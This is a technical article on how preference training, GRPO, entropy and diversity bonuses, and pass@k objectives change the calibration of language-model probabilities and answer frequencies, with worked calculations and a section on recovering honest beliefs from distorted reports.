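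With the usual KL penalty, the preference objective turns an 80/20 split among raters into near-certainty. Slocum and colleagues predicted that the same sharpening would occur on factual questions, so that a model would put nearly all its probability on its top-ranked option whether or not that option was right.

Researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, after Hugging Face had fine-tuned it on example conversations. They trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and recorded how it divided its probability among the letters A to D. After DPO, the model was clearly less well calibrated.

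Wang and colleagues also prove that the divergence between two models bounds the difference in their expected calibration error (ECE). Keeping a model close to its reference during training therefore limits how much its calibration can change. But the bound doesn't show whether calibration will improve or worsen, and a weak penalty on divergence lets the model move far from the reference.

### Why a correctness reward leaves confident errors alone

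Most of the newer experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores each one 1 or 0. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one.

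If six answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect, so it never corrects a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only an 8% chance of producing a right answer in a group of eight.

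Even when the group contains right answers, a wrong one scores 0 whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. The reward discourages wrong answers but, unlike a proper scoring rule, doesn't penalize them more when the model is confident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) goes further, concluding that nothing in the objective makes a confident error less likely.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model, during GRPO training with extended reasoning turned off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and PCE, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a fall in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03). The model became more accurate, but its more uniform confidence gave users less help in deciding which answers to check.

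### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied the amount of narrowing directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with GRPO, adding an entropy term with a weight of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. The negative weight rewards narrower distributions. For each model, they compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong solutions.

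Before training, the model generally gave right solutions higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and shrank the gap between them. The negative weight strengthened both effects, while the positive weights weakened them, 0.002 more than 0.001. Entropy also fell most with the negative weight and least with 0.002.

This is the most direct evidence that narrowing and overconfidence go together, because the four versions differ only in the entropy term. But average token probability is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. A 500-token solution with an average of 0.99 per token has a total probability of only 0.7%, and neither figure estimates the chance that its final answer is correct. A model could also raise the average just by settling on fixed phrasing for its reasoning. The shrinking gap is more informative than the rise, because it means these probabilities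 became worse at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure.

The entropy weights are also much smaller than in the idealised calculation for a correctness reward, where a 60% belief needed a weight of about 0.49 to stay at 60%. At a weight of 0.002, the optimum for that belief is almost 100%. The scales aren't directly comparable, because Jin and colleagues average entropy over tokens and GRPO rescales the rewards, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. The entropy bonus probably helped by slowing the model as it became more certain. If so, the benefit could shrink with longer training.

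### Why GRPO narrows the distribution

In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. By step 240, confidence was close to 100% for both right and wrong solutions. They attribute this to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one batch of answers can move each token's probability. The usual setting stops pushing a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. They argue that this preserves upward drift but cuts off downward pushes, and that the KL penalty then pulls lowered probabilities back up.

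That can't be the whole explanation, because clipping limits pushes in both directions. Experiments by Jin and colleagues also show that entropy falls without any clipping. The accuracies here are averages over five maths benchmarks, on which the model scored 20.4% before training:

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual clipping (−20% to +20%) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper limit raised to +28% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
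| Lower limit moved to −28% | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Jin and colleagues trace the narrowing mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens are sampled more often, so training raises their probabilities more often. Negative advantages broaden the distribution because they mostly lower tokens that were already likely. The upper clipping limit adds to the imbalance. A token with a probability of 1% stops being pushed up once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. This would explain why raising the upper limit kept the distribution broad.

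The accuracies differ by about three percentage points, although entropy varies by a factor of 60. The adaptive bonus, which switches on whenever entropy falls below its level before training, gave slightly higher accuracy than plain GRPO. So most of the narrowing wasn't needed for the gain in accuracy, at least on these benchmarks. But higher entropy doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty. Jin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's entropy on a prompt and its accuracy there, so a model can give varied answers overall without varying them on the questions it tends to get wrong.

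Confidence in wrong answers also rises for the simpler reason that a correctness reward is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer with full confidence. If the model can't tell certain questions apart, its confidence in the same answer rises for all of them, including those where that answer is wrong. This happens even if the algorithm has no faults, and a better clipping rule would only delay it.

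### When a falling ECE hides overconfidence

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the log score of the correct option. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and two kinds of task, common-sense questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. Each model trained on 500 examples from one dataset per task and also took a test from a dataset it hadn't trained on. Confidence was the probability of the token that stated the decision. The results for the eight-billion-parameter model, in percent, are as follows:

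| Test | Accuracy: before | Supervised | GRPO | ECE: before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.6 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 81.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| XSTest (new) | 83.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

GRPO lowered ECE on every test and at every model size. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the drop to higher accuracy, and the figures support this, so the drop is weak evidence against the claim that GRPO harms calibration. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence. The sum equals average confidence if a model is overconfident throughout, as these models nearly were. On CommonsenseQA, the sum was 97.3% before training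 and 98.6% after GRPO, so the model was about as confident as before but answered more questions correctly. After supervised fine-tuning, its average confidence was at most 87.3%.

However, the models differed in more than their training objective. The GRPO models reasoned before deciding, while the supervised models learned to state a decision immediately. After a chain of reasoning, the decision token mostly copies the conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning included doubts. When Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question from the untrained models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decision tokens already had a probability above 0.99, so GRPO could hardly have made this measure of confidence worse. The supervised models' better calibration may come from the proper score, from answering without reasoning, or from both. Comparing answer frequencies across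 the 64 runs would have been fairer.

Training with a bad reward doesn't always measurably worsen calibration either. Sahoo used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a further reward for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The run was short, at 750 steps, and its KL penalty of 0.1 kept the model fairly close to its starting point. At first, the model also corrected the planted answers in two of three sampled prompts. The test used the probabilities of A to D immediately after the question, so it would not have detected a change that appeared only in the model's wording.

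These experiments are good evidence that correctness rewards raise confidence faster than accuracy when confidence has room to rise. They don't establish the typical size of the effect, because nearly every experiment measures confidence differently. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### When widening improved calibration

The best evidence on widening comes from Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy and the pull towards the reference model separate weights, α and β. A ratio α/β of 1 is ordinary DPO, and higher ratios flatten the distribution over whole replies. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of the same Mistral model at several ratios and measured ECE, the Brier score and accuracy on MMLU and TruthfulQA.

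Higher ratios consistently lowered calibration error, which soon fell below that of the model before preference training. Accuracy stayed close to the DPO model's. At ratios slightly above 1, the model had higher accuracy and lower calibration error than the DPO model.

The larger entropy weight may have helped by making the letter probabilities less extreme, after DPO had made them too extreme. This is more likely than a gain in honesty about facts, because the objective at α = 1 is to match raters' preferences, and it doesn't score the probability that an answer is true.

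If that is right, an ordinary temperature should work about as well on these questions. Each answer is a single-letter token, so flattening the probabilities of whole answers is the same as flattening those of individual tokens. In theory, a ratio of 2 gives the same letter probabilities as DPO at temperature 2. If DPO gives one of two letters 99%, both methods reduce this to 91%. Neither would change which letter is most likely, so the small gain in accuracy must come from differences in training. A useful control would be the DPO model with a temperature fitted to held-out questions. Soft Preference Learning has a clearer advantage on longer replies, where high token temperatures soon produce gibberish.

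The multiple-choice tests also hide a cost, because accuracy there depends only on the most likely letter. When a model writes out a solution by sampling, flattening makes it choose good answers less often. Slocum and colleagues measured this on grade-school maths problems:

| | Ordinary DPO | DPO at temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, one attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
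| Hard problems, one attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard problems, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The extra variety helps on hard problems when a checker can pick out one success from many attempts. On easy problems with one attempt, it lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. So a model can have better-calibrated letter probabilities and still give the user a wrong answer more often.

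### Methods that measured variety but not calibration

Many experiments on widening outputs report only their variety and quality. Mahapatra measured perplexity, style and repetition in experiments with entropy weights up to 5. Perplexity rose steeply, but we can't infer the effect on calibration from that, because a model can have a poor log score and still be calibrated, like a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

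*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards answers for being both good and different. A trained classifier groups the answers to a prompt by meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. The trainer multiplies this share by the ordinary reward, so a useless answer earns little even if it is unusual.

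DARLING preserved variety and also produced better answers than GRPO. In a test that counts distinct answers to open-ended prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.28 before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. Its win rate on a standard chat benchmark was 31.9% before training, 48.7% after GRPO and 55.2% after DARLING. On competition maths, a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one attempt was 23.4% with GRPO and 26.9% with DARLING. Its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts was 53.4% with GRPO and 61.0% with DARLING.

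The main experiments did not measure calibration, but a calculation gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose the classifier groups solutions by their final answer, and a correct one earns 1. If the model gives answer a with probability p(a), and a is right with probability q(a), then giving a earns on average

q(a) · (1 − p(a)).

Training favours whichever answer earns more reward, so it settles when the answers earn the same. On questions with two possible answers, this means q · (1 − p) = (1 − q) · p, which gives p = q. With large groups of samples, the reward therefore produces honest answer frequencies on these questions.

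This doesn't hold in general. With three answers whose chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, training settles at 67%, 33% and 0%. Small groups add another error, because the trainer subtracts the group's average reward and each answer affects the diversity of the others. With eight answers per question, training moves a belief of 70% to 77% and a belief of 90% to 100%. A plain correctness reward would distort these beliefs more overall, taking both to 100% at its optimum.

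The classifier that Li and colleagues trained for maths compares whole solutions, so it may treat two routes to the same answer as different. The model could then get the full reward by reaching one answer in several ways, with no incentive to keep some probability on other answers. The classifier's definition of "different" could therefore matter more for calibration than the weight given to diversity. When the reward was based on unusual four-word sequences instead, the model learned to switch languages or comment on the problem's difficulty, and its accuracy on one attempt fell to 22.5%, below plain GRPO.

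*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training examples instead of the reward. The method samples many replies to a prompt and scores their quality. It then pairs the most unusual high-scoring reply, as the better example, with the most common low-scoring reply, as the worse one, and trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Before training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. The method increased the variety of these attributes by up to 30% over the original model and up to 46% over standard DPO. The evaluation measured variety by the share of unique attributes and quality by a reward model's score, neither of which measures calibration.

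Calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply to an invented name, because there is no correct answer. One could still check whether the model's names match those that people have, or those that people write in stories. Lanchantin and colleagues instead aim to make all high-quality replies about equally likely. In this test every valid reply has the same reward, so the preferred reply in a pair is the rarer one. DPO normally trains the model to predict which reply a rater would prefer, but here it trains the model to favour rarer replies, so the resulting probabilities no longer estimate anyone's preferences.

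Other methods try to keep variety during supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mention losses that spread the target over several tokens, match the outputs to high-entropy distributions or update only a few of the model's token scores. If a loss replaces the observed token with a more spread-out target, the model's ideal probabilities become those of the new target, as with label smoothing. Calibration then improves only if the added spread happens to correct an error the model would otherwise make.

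### How two errors can cancel

Suppose preference training multiplies a model's log odds by three. A calibrated probability of 70% then becomes 93%. A variety bonus that divides the log odds by three would bring it back to 70%. But the same bonus would turn 70% into 57% in a model that was already calibrated.

An improper bonus can therefore improve measured calibration even though it doesn't reward honest probabilities. It introduces an error that offsets one created by other training, and the two cancel exactly only if they have the same form and size. Overconfidence usually varies across answers, so flattening all the probabilities by the same amount can improve calibration on average while worsening it for some answers.

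For example, suppose a model answers two-option questions, half of them easy and half hard. It is right on 97% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones:

| | Accuracy | Confidence before flattening | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 97% | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| Hard half | 60% | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| ECE | | 0.160 | 0.106 | 0.112 |

At temperature 2, ECE falls by a third. But on easy questions, the model goes from 2 percentage points overconfident to 6 points underconfident, while on hard questions it is still 15 points overconfident. Raising the temperature to 3 further improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it enough on easy ones to increase the total error.

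A proper score averaged over all the questions would hide this too. The average log score improves from −0.566 to −0.446 at temperature 2, because the gain on hard questions outweighs the loss on easy ones. The log score for the easy half falls from −0.148 to −0.165, so someone who uses the model only for easy questions would be better off without the flattening. Someone who checks every answer below 95% confidence would have to check all the answers after the flattening, instead of only those in the hard half.

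The problem is worse if training has made all the confidences similar. If the model gives 98% confidence on both halves, an engineer can get an ECE of zero by lowering every confidence to the average accuracy of 78.5%, but the user still can't use the confidences to tell the easy questions from the hard ones.

The timing of the bonus therefore matters. Flattening the probabilities after training can lower confidence, but it can't recover a distinction they have already lost. A bonus during training might preserve that distinction. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest this, since their positive entropy weights kept a wider gap between right and wrong solutions, but their measure isn't good enough to establish it.

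### An experiment that could tell these explanations apart

A decisive experiment would start with one reasonably well-calibrated pretrained model and train copies on the same questions with different objectives. One copy would get only a correctness reward. Others would get the same reward plus an entropy bonus, with weights ranging from the tiny values trainers commonly use to values large enough to flatten the final distribution. Another would get a diversity reward based on final answers. Two more would train on the Brier score, one of them with an added entropy bonus.

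The researchers would then fit a temperature to each finished model on held-out questions and compare log scores on new ones. If the bonus only cancels overconfidence, the model trained on correctness alone should score as well as the model trained with the bonus once each has its own temperature. If the bonus preserves information about which answers are right, the model trained with it should still score better. For the copy trained on the Brier score, adding the bonus should in theory make its probabilities worse, except where the bonus happens to correct overfitting.

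Some questions should have a known chance for each answer, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents the prompt describes. The researchers could then compare each reported probability directly with the correct one instead of inferring the correct one from averages. They should group the other questions by how often the original model got them right, and report whether the trained models were overconfident or underconfident at each level of difficulty. An overall average would hide the problem in the easy-and-hard example.

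They would also need to record token probabilities, how often the model gives each final answer over perhaps a hundred runs, and its stated confidence. A bonus on tokens could make a model's wording more varied without changing how often it reaches each answer. It could also change how often the model reaches each answer while leaving the final token's probability close to 1.

Finally, the test would have to be large. With 1,000 questions, Sahoo's 95% interval for the original model's ECE ran from 0.075 to 0.126. Detecting a difference of 0.006 between two models at that level of noise would take roughly 40,000 questions if their errors were independent. Giving both models the same questions should reduce that number, but researchers would still have to repeat each training run several times, because two runs with the same objective can differ in calibration.

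## Should a model sample answers in proportion to its beliefs?

A model can have honest beliefs without sampling its answers in proportion to them. The best answer to give depends on what the answer is for as well as on what the model believes. Suppose a model thinks that A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the user will see one answer. If the model always answers A, it is right 70% of the time. If it samples in proportion to its beliefs, it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a type of rash is 70% likely to be eczema and 30% likely to be ringworm can treat every patient who has it for eczema without being dishonest.

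### Representing a range of views

Proportional sampling makes more sense when the answers are opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that gave the first answer 99% of the time would rarely give the answers chosen by the other 45% of people. Proportional sampling would give each answer as often as people chose it. But each user would still see only one answer, and would learn more from a list of all four with their shares.

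Even when a model gives each answer in the correct proportion, the proportions don't show whether people disagree with each other or are each torn between answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, give the example of people looking at Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Half of them may feel content and the other half sad, or every one of them may be torn equally between the two. A model that answers "content" half the time matches both populations. Finding out how a particular viewer interprets the painting helps if the viewers disagree, but not if each viewer is torn, in which case more evidence might help.

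### Trying until something works

The best policy changes again when a checker can recognise the right answer and the model keeps trying until it succeeds. Suppose the attempts are independent, as they are when a developer runs many copies of a model in parallel and none of them sees the others' work. If the right answer is i and the model gives it with probability pᵢ, success takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average. Averaging over the model's beliefs qᵢ gives

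expected attempts = Σᵢ qᵢ / pᵢ.

Adding a little probability to answer i lowers this total at a rate of qᵢ/pᵢ². At the optimum the rate is the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability between two answers would help. So pᵢ is proportional to √qᵢ, and the minimum is (Σ √qᵢ)². With beliefs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Sampling probabilities | Average attempts |
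|---|---|---|
| In proportion to belief | 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 |
| All answers equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 |
| Square root of belief | 83%, 8.4%, 8.4% | 1.42 |
| In order, without repeats | – | 1.03 |

Proportional sampling does badly because of the rare cases. The right answer is one of the two unlikely ones only 2% of the time, but finding it then takes 100 attempts on average, so these cases account for two of the three expected attempts. Always giving the most likely answer is even worse, because 2% of the time it never finds the right answer.

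In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), Press derived the square-root rule for airport security. If officers screen travellers in proportion to each traveller's prior probability of being a threat, they keep screening the same innocent people and on average do no better than picking at random. The same rule appears in information theory, where *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits it to Sundaresan, who studied a guesser with no memory of earlier guesses.

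Press also notes that a searcher who can keep track of past attempts should try each candidate once, starting with the most probable. A model that can read its earlier attempts should therefore search this way instead of sampling. The advantage can be modest, though: with many equally likely candidates, ordered search takes about half as many attempts as independent sampling.

The rule also has a version for attempts that can fail even when the approach is right. Graduate Descent's blog post *Sqrt-biased sampling* illustrates it with a forgetful cook who sometimes botches the special recipe he is looking for. If an attempt at candidate i succeeds with probability sᵢ when i is right, the best pᵢ is proportional to √(qᵢ/sᵢ). Suppose a geometry problem needs a classical proof with probability 0.6 and coordinates with probability 0.4, and the model carries out the right method correctly every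 time if it is classical but only one time in four if it is coordinates. The model should use coordinates in 62% of its attempts, even though they are less likely to be the right method.

Taking the square roots of a model's beliefs and rescaling them is the same as applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers. Under these assumptions, a model with honest beliefs does best by sampling at a fairly high temperature, and its answer frequencies will understate its confidence in the leading answer.

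### A fixed number of attempts

In practice there is usually a limit on attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model believes A with probability q, and it answers A with probability p. It fails only if every attempt gives the same wrong answer, so

chance of failure = q · (1 − p)^k + (1 − q) · p^k.

For k of 2 or more, setting the derivative to zero gives q · (1 − p)^(k−1) = (1 − q) · p^(k−1), or

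p / (1 − p) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/(k−1)).

The best policy is therefore to sample from the belief at temperature k − 1. For k = 2 the temperature is 1, so the frequencies match the belief, and more attempts call for a flatter distribution. The results for a belief of 0.9 are as follows:

| Attempts k | Best frequency of A | Success, always A | Success, proportional | Success, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
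| 1 | 100% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 | 68% | 90% | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 58% | 90% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

The gain depends on having a checker and enough time to use it. A single answer from the policy that is best for four attempts is right only 64% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that always answers A.

With three or more possible answers, the temperature rule no longer holds. Adding a little probability to answer i raises the chance of success at a rate of k · qᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(k−1), and this rate must be the same for every answer the model uses. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) derive the solution in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, and under it the model may drop the least likely answers. Beliefs of 60%, 30% and 10% lead to frequencies of 67%, 33% and 0% for two attempts, and 51%, 38% and 11% for four.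 In the idealised calculation for these beliefs, DARLING's diversity reward would produce the same frequencies as two attempts, because both objectives equalise q · (1 − p) across the answers in use. If the classifier groups solutions by final answer, a trainer who uses that reward is in effect preparing the model for two attempts.

### Training for many attempts

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model so overconfident that it benefits less from extra attempts. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer competition maths problems without written reasoning. Between the first and fourth pass over the training data, its accuracy on one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model had come to assign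 high probability to many wrong answers, so extra attempts mostly repeated them.

The proposed remedy replaces the log loss with −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), where p is the probability of the training answer and N is the planned number of attempts. Once p is well above 1/N, raising it further barely reduces this loss. In a version with written reasoning and N = 64, the success rate over 64 attempts after five training passes was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training, but accuracy on one attempt was lower, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%. For direct answers, no single N gave the best results at every number of attempts.

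This loss is also improper for N above 1. With two answers and N = 4, a model with a 90% belief in one answer minimizes the loss by assigning it a probability of about 66%. Training for many attempts can therefore change the token probabilities, which a decoding rule does not do.

Reinforcement learning can target pass@k too, an approach that *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces to Tang and colleagues. Chen, Qin and colleagues describe one version in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The trainer samples several answers to a question and forms groups of k from them. A group earns the full reward if any of its answers is right, and each answer gets credit from the groups it belongs to. Suppose there are eight answers and k = 4. Once five are right, every group of four contains a right answer,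 so all groups earn the same reward and training stops updating the model on that question. Ordinary training would continue until all eight were right. This helps explain why the model's entropy didn't collapse in their experiments.

Chen, Qin and colleagues report that the method raised pass@k without lowering accuracy on one attempt, but other researchers have found that one-attempt accuracy falls. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. If a model solves a question with probability s, the pass@k update for that question is the ordinary update multiplied by k · (1 − s)^(k−1). Both updates push in the same direction on any single question, but pass@k gives far more weight to hard ones. At k = 4, the multiplier for a question the model solves 10% of the time is 729 times the multiplier for one it solves 90% of the time.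 If learning the hard questions makes the model worse at the easy ones, average accuracy on one attempt can fall while pass@k rises.

The two-answer example is an extreme case because the model can't tell the questions where A is right from those where B is right, so any probability it moves to B helps on some questions and hurts on others. If the model could tell them apart, it could answer each correctly every time and wouldn't need variety. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Whether pass@k training lowers single-attempt accuracy depends on how much the questions interfere with one another and whether the extra exploration helps the model find better methods. Barakat and colleagues point out that this drop in accuracy matters wherever time is short, money is limited or no reliable checker exists.

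Slocum and colleagues found a similar trade-off in preference-trained models. On the hard grade-school problems, the extra variety from Soft Preference Learning helped over many attempts, and the method needed only 84 to match what ordinary DPO achieved with 128. But ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, both in that set and in a set of competition problems, because the model's favoured approach usually works on those and variety mostly adds errors. Raising the token temperature to 1.2 hurt results in nearly every test, whereas the equivalent setting for whole replies did fairly well. So the benefit depends on how the variety is produced as well as how much there is.

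### Variety as a response to an uncertain reward

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model should vary its answers because nobody knows exactly which reward is right, rather than because variety earns a bonus. For example, a user who asks for a story may not say what kind they like, or a reward model may be wrong. They criticise entropy bonuses for making a model give some probability to every answer, including terrible ones. Diversity bonuses can also rank a varied but poor set of answers above a better, more uniform one.

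The *ROSA* method replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. The trainer samples n answers and scores the set by its best answer under each possible reward, then averages these scores, weighted by the rewards' probabilities. If each possible reward favours a different answer and all are equally probable, the optimum for any n of 2 or more is to give those answers equally often. Pass@k with an uncertain right answer is a special case in which a different answer is correct under each possible reward. With a single known reward, always giving the same best answer is still optimal for any n.

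Both parts of the method matter. In one experiment, a small model generated integers under two exactly opposite rewards, one favouring odd numbers whenever the other favoured even ones. The rewards averaged zero for every output, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds. In another experiment, each of four rewards required correct maths solutions in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly mid-length solutions, while ROSA covered all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. In a third, a model was trained with eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the correct answers. ROSA coped better with the faulty judges than ordinary training or methods that penalise disagreement among judges.

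This gives a better reason for variety than a bonus that rewards it for its own sake, because the amount of variety follows from a stated uncertainty and number of attempts. But someone must still supply the distribution over rewards, and a poor one will produce the wrong variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also call the resulting variety "calibrated", which is misleading if it suggests that answer frequencies equal beliefs. Under their formula, when n = 4, the model gives the answer that scores highest under a reward with a probability of 90% only 68% of the time. The objective also assumes that the best of several answers is the one that matters, which isn't true for a user who reads only one.

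### When people read frequencies as confidence

The main objection to all these policies is that many people treat a model's answer frequencies as its confidence. One common method, *self-consistency*, takes the share of samples that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. *CaliDist* (2026) includes this method as a baseline, with samples drawn at a temperature of 1.5. If 12 of 15 samples agree, the confidence is 0.8. If a model sampled optimally for four attempts, the method would turn a 90% belief into a confidence of about 68%.

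Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, show that the sampling policy can change how confident a model appears when confidence is measured by agreement among its answers. They asked an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model 296 questions, ten times each at ten temperatures. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, but accuracy stayed at about 37% and stated confidence at about 50%. Measured by agreement, the model was 29 percentage points overconfident at the lowest temperature and 7 points underconfident at 1.6.

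No standard temperature avoids this. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that agreement overstated the reliability of Llama models but understated that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which tested models that describe the internal workings of other models, found that the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0. Five examples with known answers were enough to choose a good one. The error can also spread to a model's stated confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to state the share of their samples that agree, so making samples more varied would teach the model to state lower confidence.

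The objection doesn't justify sampling in proportion to belief everywhere. Always giving the most probable answer is even more misleading to anyone who infers confidence by counting answers, since a model that is 70% confident then gives the same answer every time. It is better to stop using answer frequencies both to vary output and to convey confidence.

Developers would need to disclose the temperature, any truncation, and any training reward for variety, including the number of attempts it was meant for. They would also need to say whether attempts were independent and whether a checker or a vote chose the answer the user sees. With those details, an analyst can sometimes infer the model's beliefs from how often it gives each answer, but not its belief in an answer that the policy never gives, such as the 10% option when k = 2. Users who need to know how likely an answer is to be right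 should get that probability separately, from a source that the sampling policy doesn't change.

For questions of opinion, one probability per answer isn't enough either, because it can't separate disagreement from doubt. Li and colleagues train a model to list the beliefs that people hold, how common each is, and how its holders would answer. This reduced the error in predicting particular groups' answers by up to 44% compared with the strongest alternative. But different lists can fit the same answers equally well. The method favors the shortest, and the beliefs on it may not be the ones people hold.

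## Can honest probabilities be recovered after the distortion?

A distortion can be undone only if different beliefs lead to different reports. With two outcomes, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 turns a belief of 0.9 into a report of 0.86 and a belief of 0.8 into 0.77, so a report of 0.86 can only come from a belief of 0.9. A plain reward for correct answers turns both beliefs into a report of 1, so no formula can recover the original belief. The confidence penalty with an entropy threshold merges only some beliefs, such as those from 0.80 to about 0.91 in the earlier example.

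If a decoding rule causes the distortion and the model is available, an analyst can read the original token probabilities from the model without a formula. Recovery matters when training has built the distortion into the model, or when the analyst has only the outputs.

### Undoing a known distortion

These formulas recover the belief q from the report p when there are two outcomes. Each example starts from a belief of 0.9.

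| Distortion | Report | Formula for q | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.86 | (p − ε/2) / (1 − ε) | 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.75 | p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T) | 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.5 | 0.79 | p + λ · p(1 − p) · ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.79 + 0.11 = 0.90 |

If the formulas give a belief above 1, the model hasn't reached the optimum they assume. Under the same label smoothing, for example, a report of 0.97 would imply a belief of 1.02.

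Corrections that recover the original probabilities also magnify errors about rare outcomes. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, smoothing multiplies every token's probability by 0.9 and then adds two in a million. A token with a true probability of one in a million should therefore get 2.9 in a million. If the model's figure is 10% too high, the recovered probability is 32% too high.

Label smoothing can lose information in practice even though its formula is invertible. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that on an example with one observed label, the smoothed loss is lowest when all the wrong answers get equal probability. A network that fits its training examples very closely may therefore give "dog" and "lorry" the same probability for a photo of a cat, and inverting the formula can't restore a difference that the network never learned.

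### Link functions

A *link function* maps probabilities to the scores that a model outputs, and its inverse maps the scores back. Some improper objectives still produce scores that the right inverse link can convert to honest probabilities.

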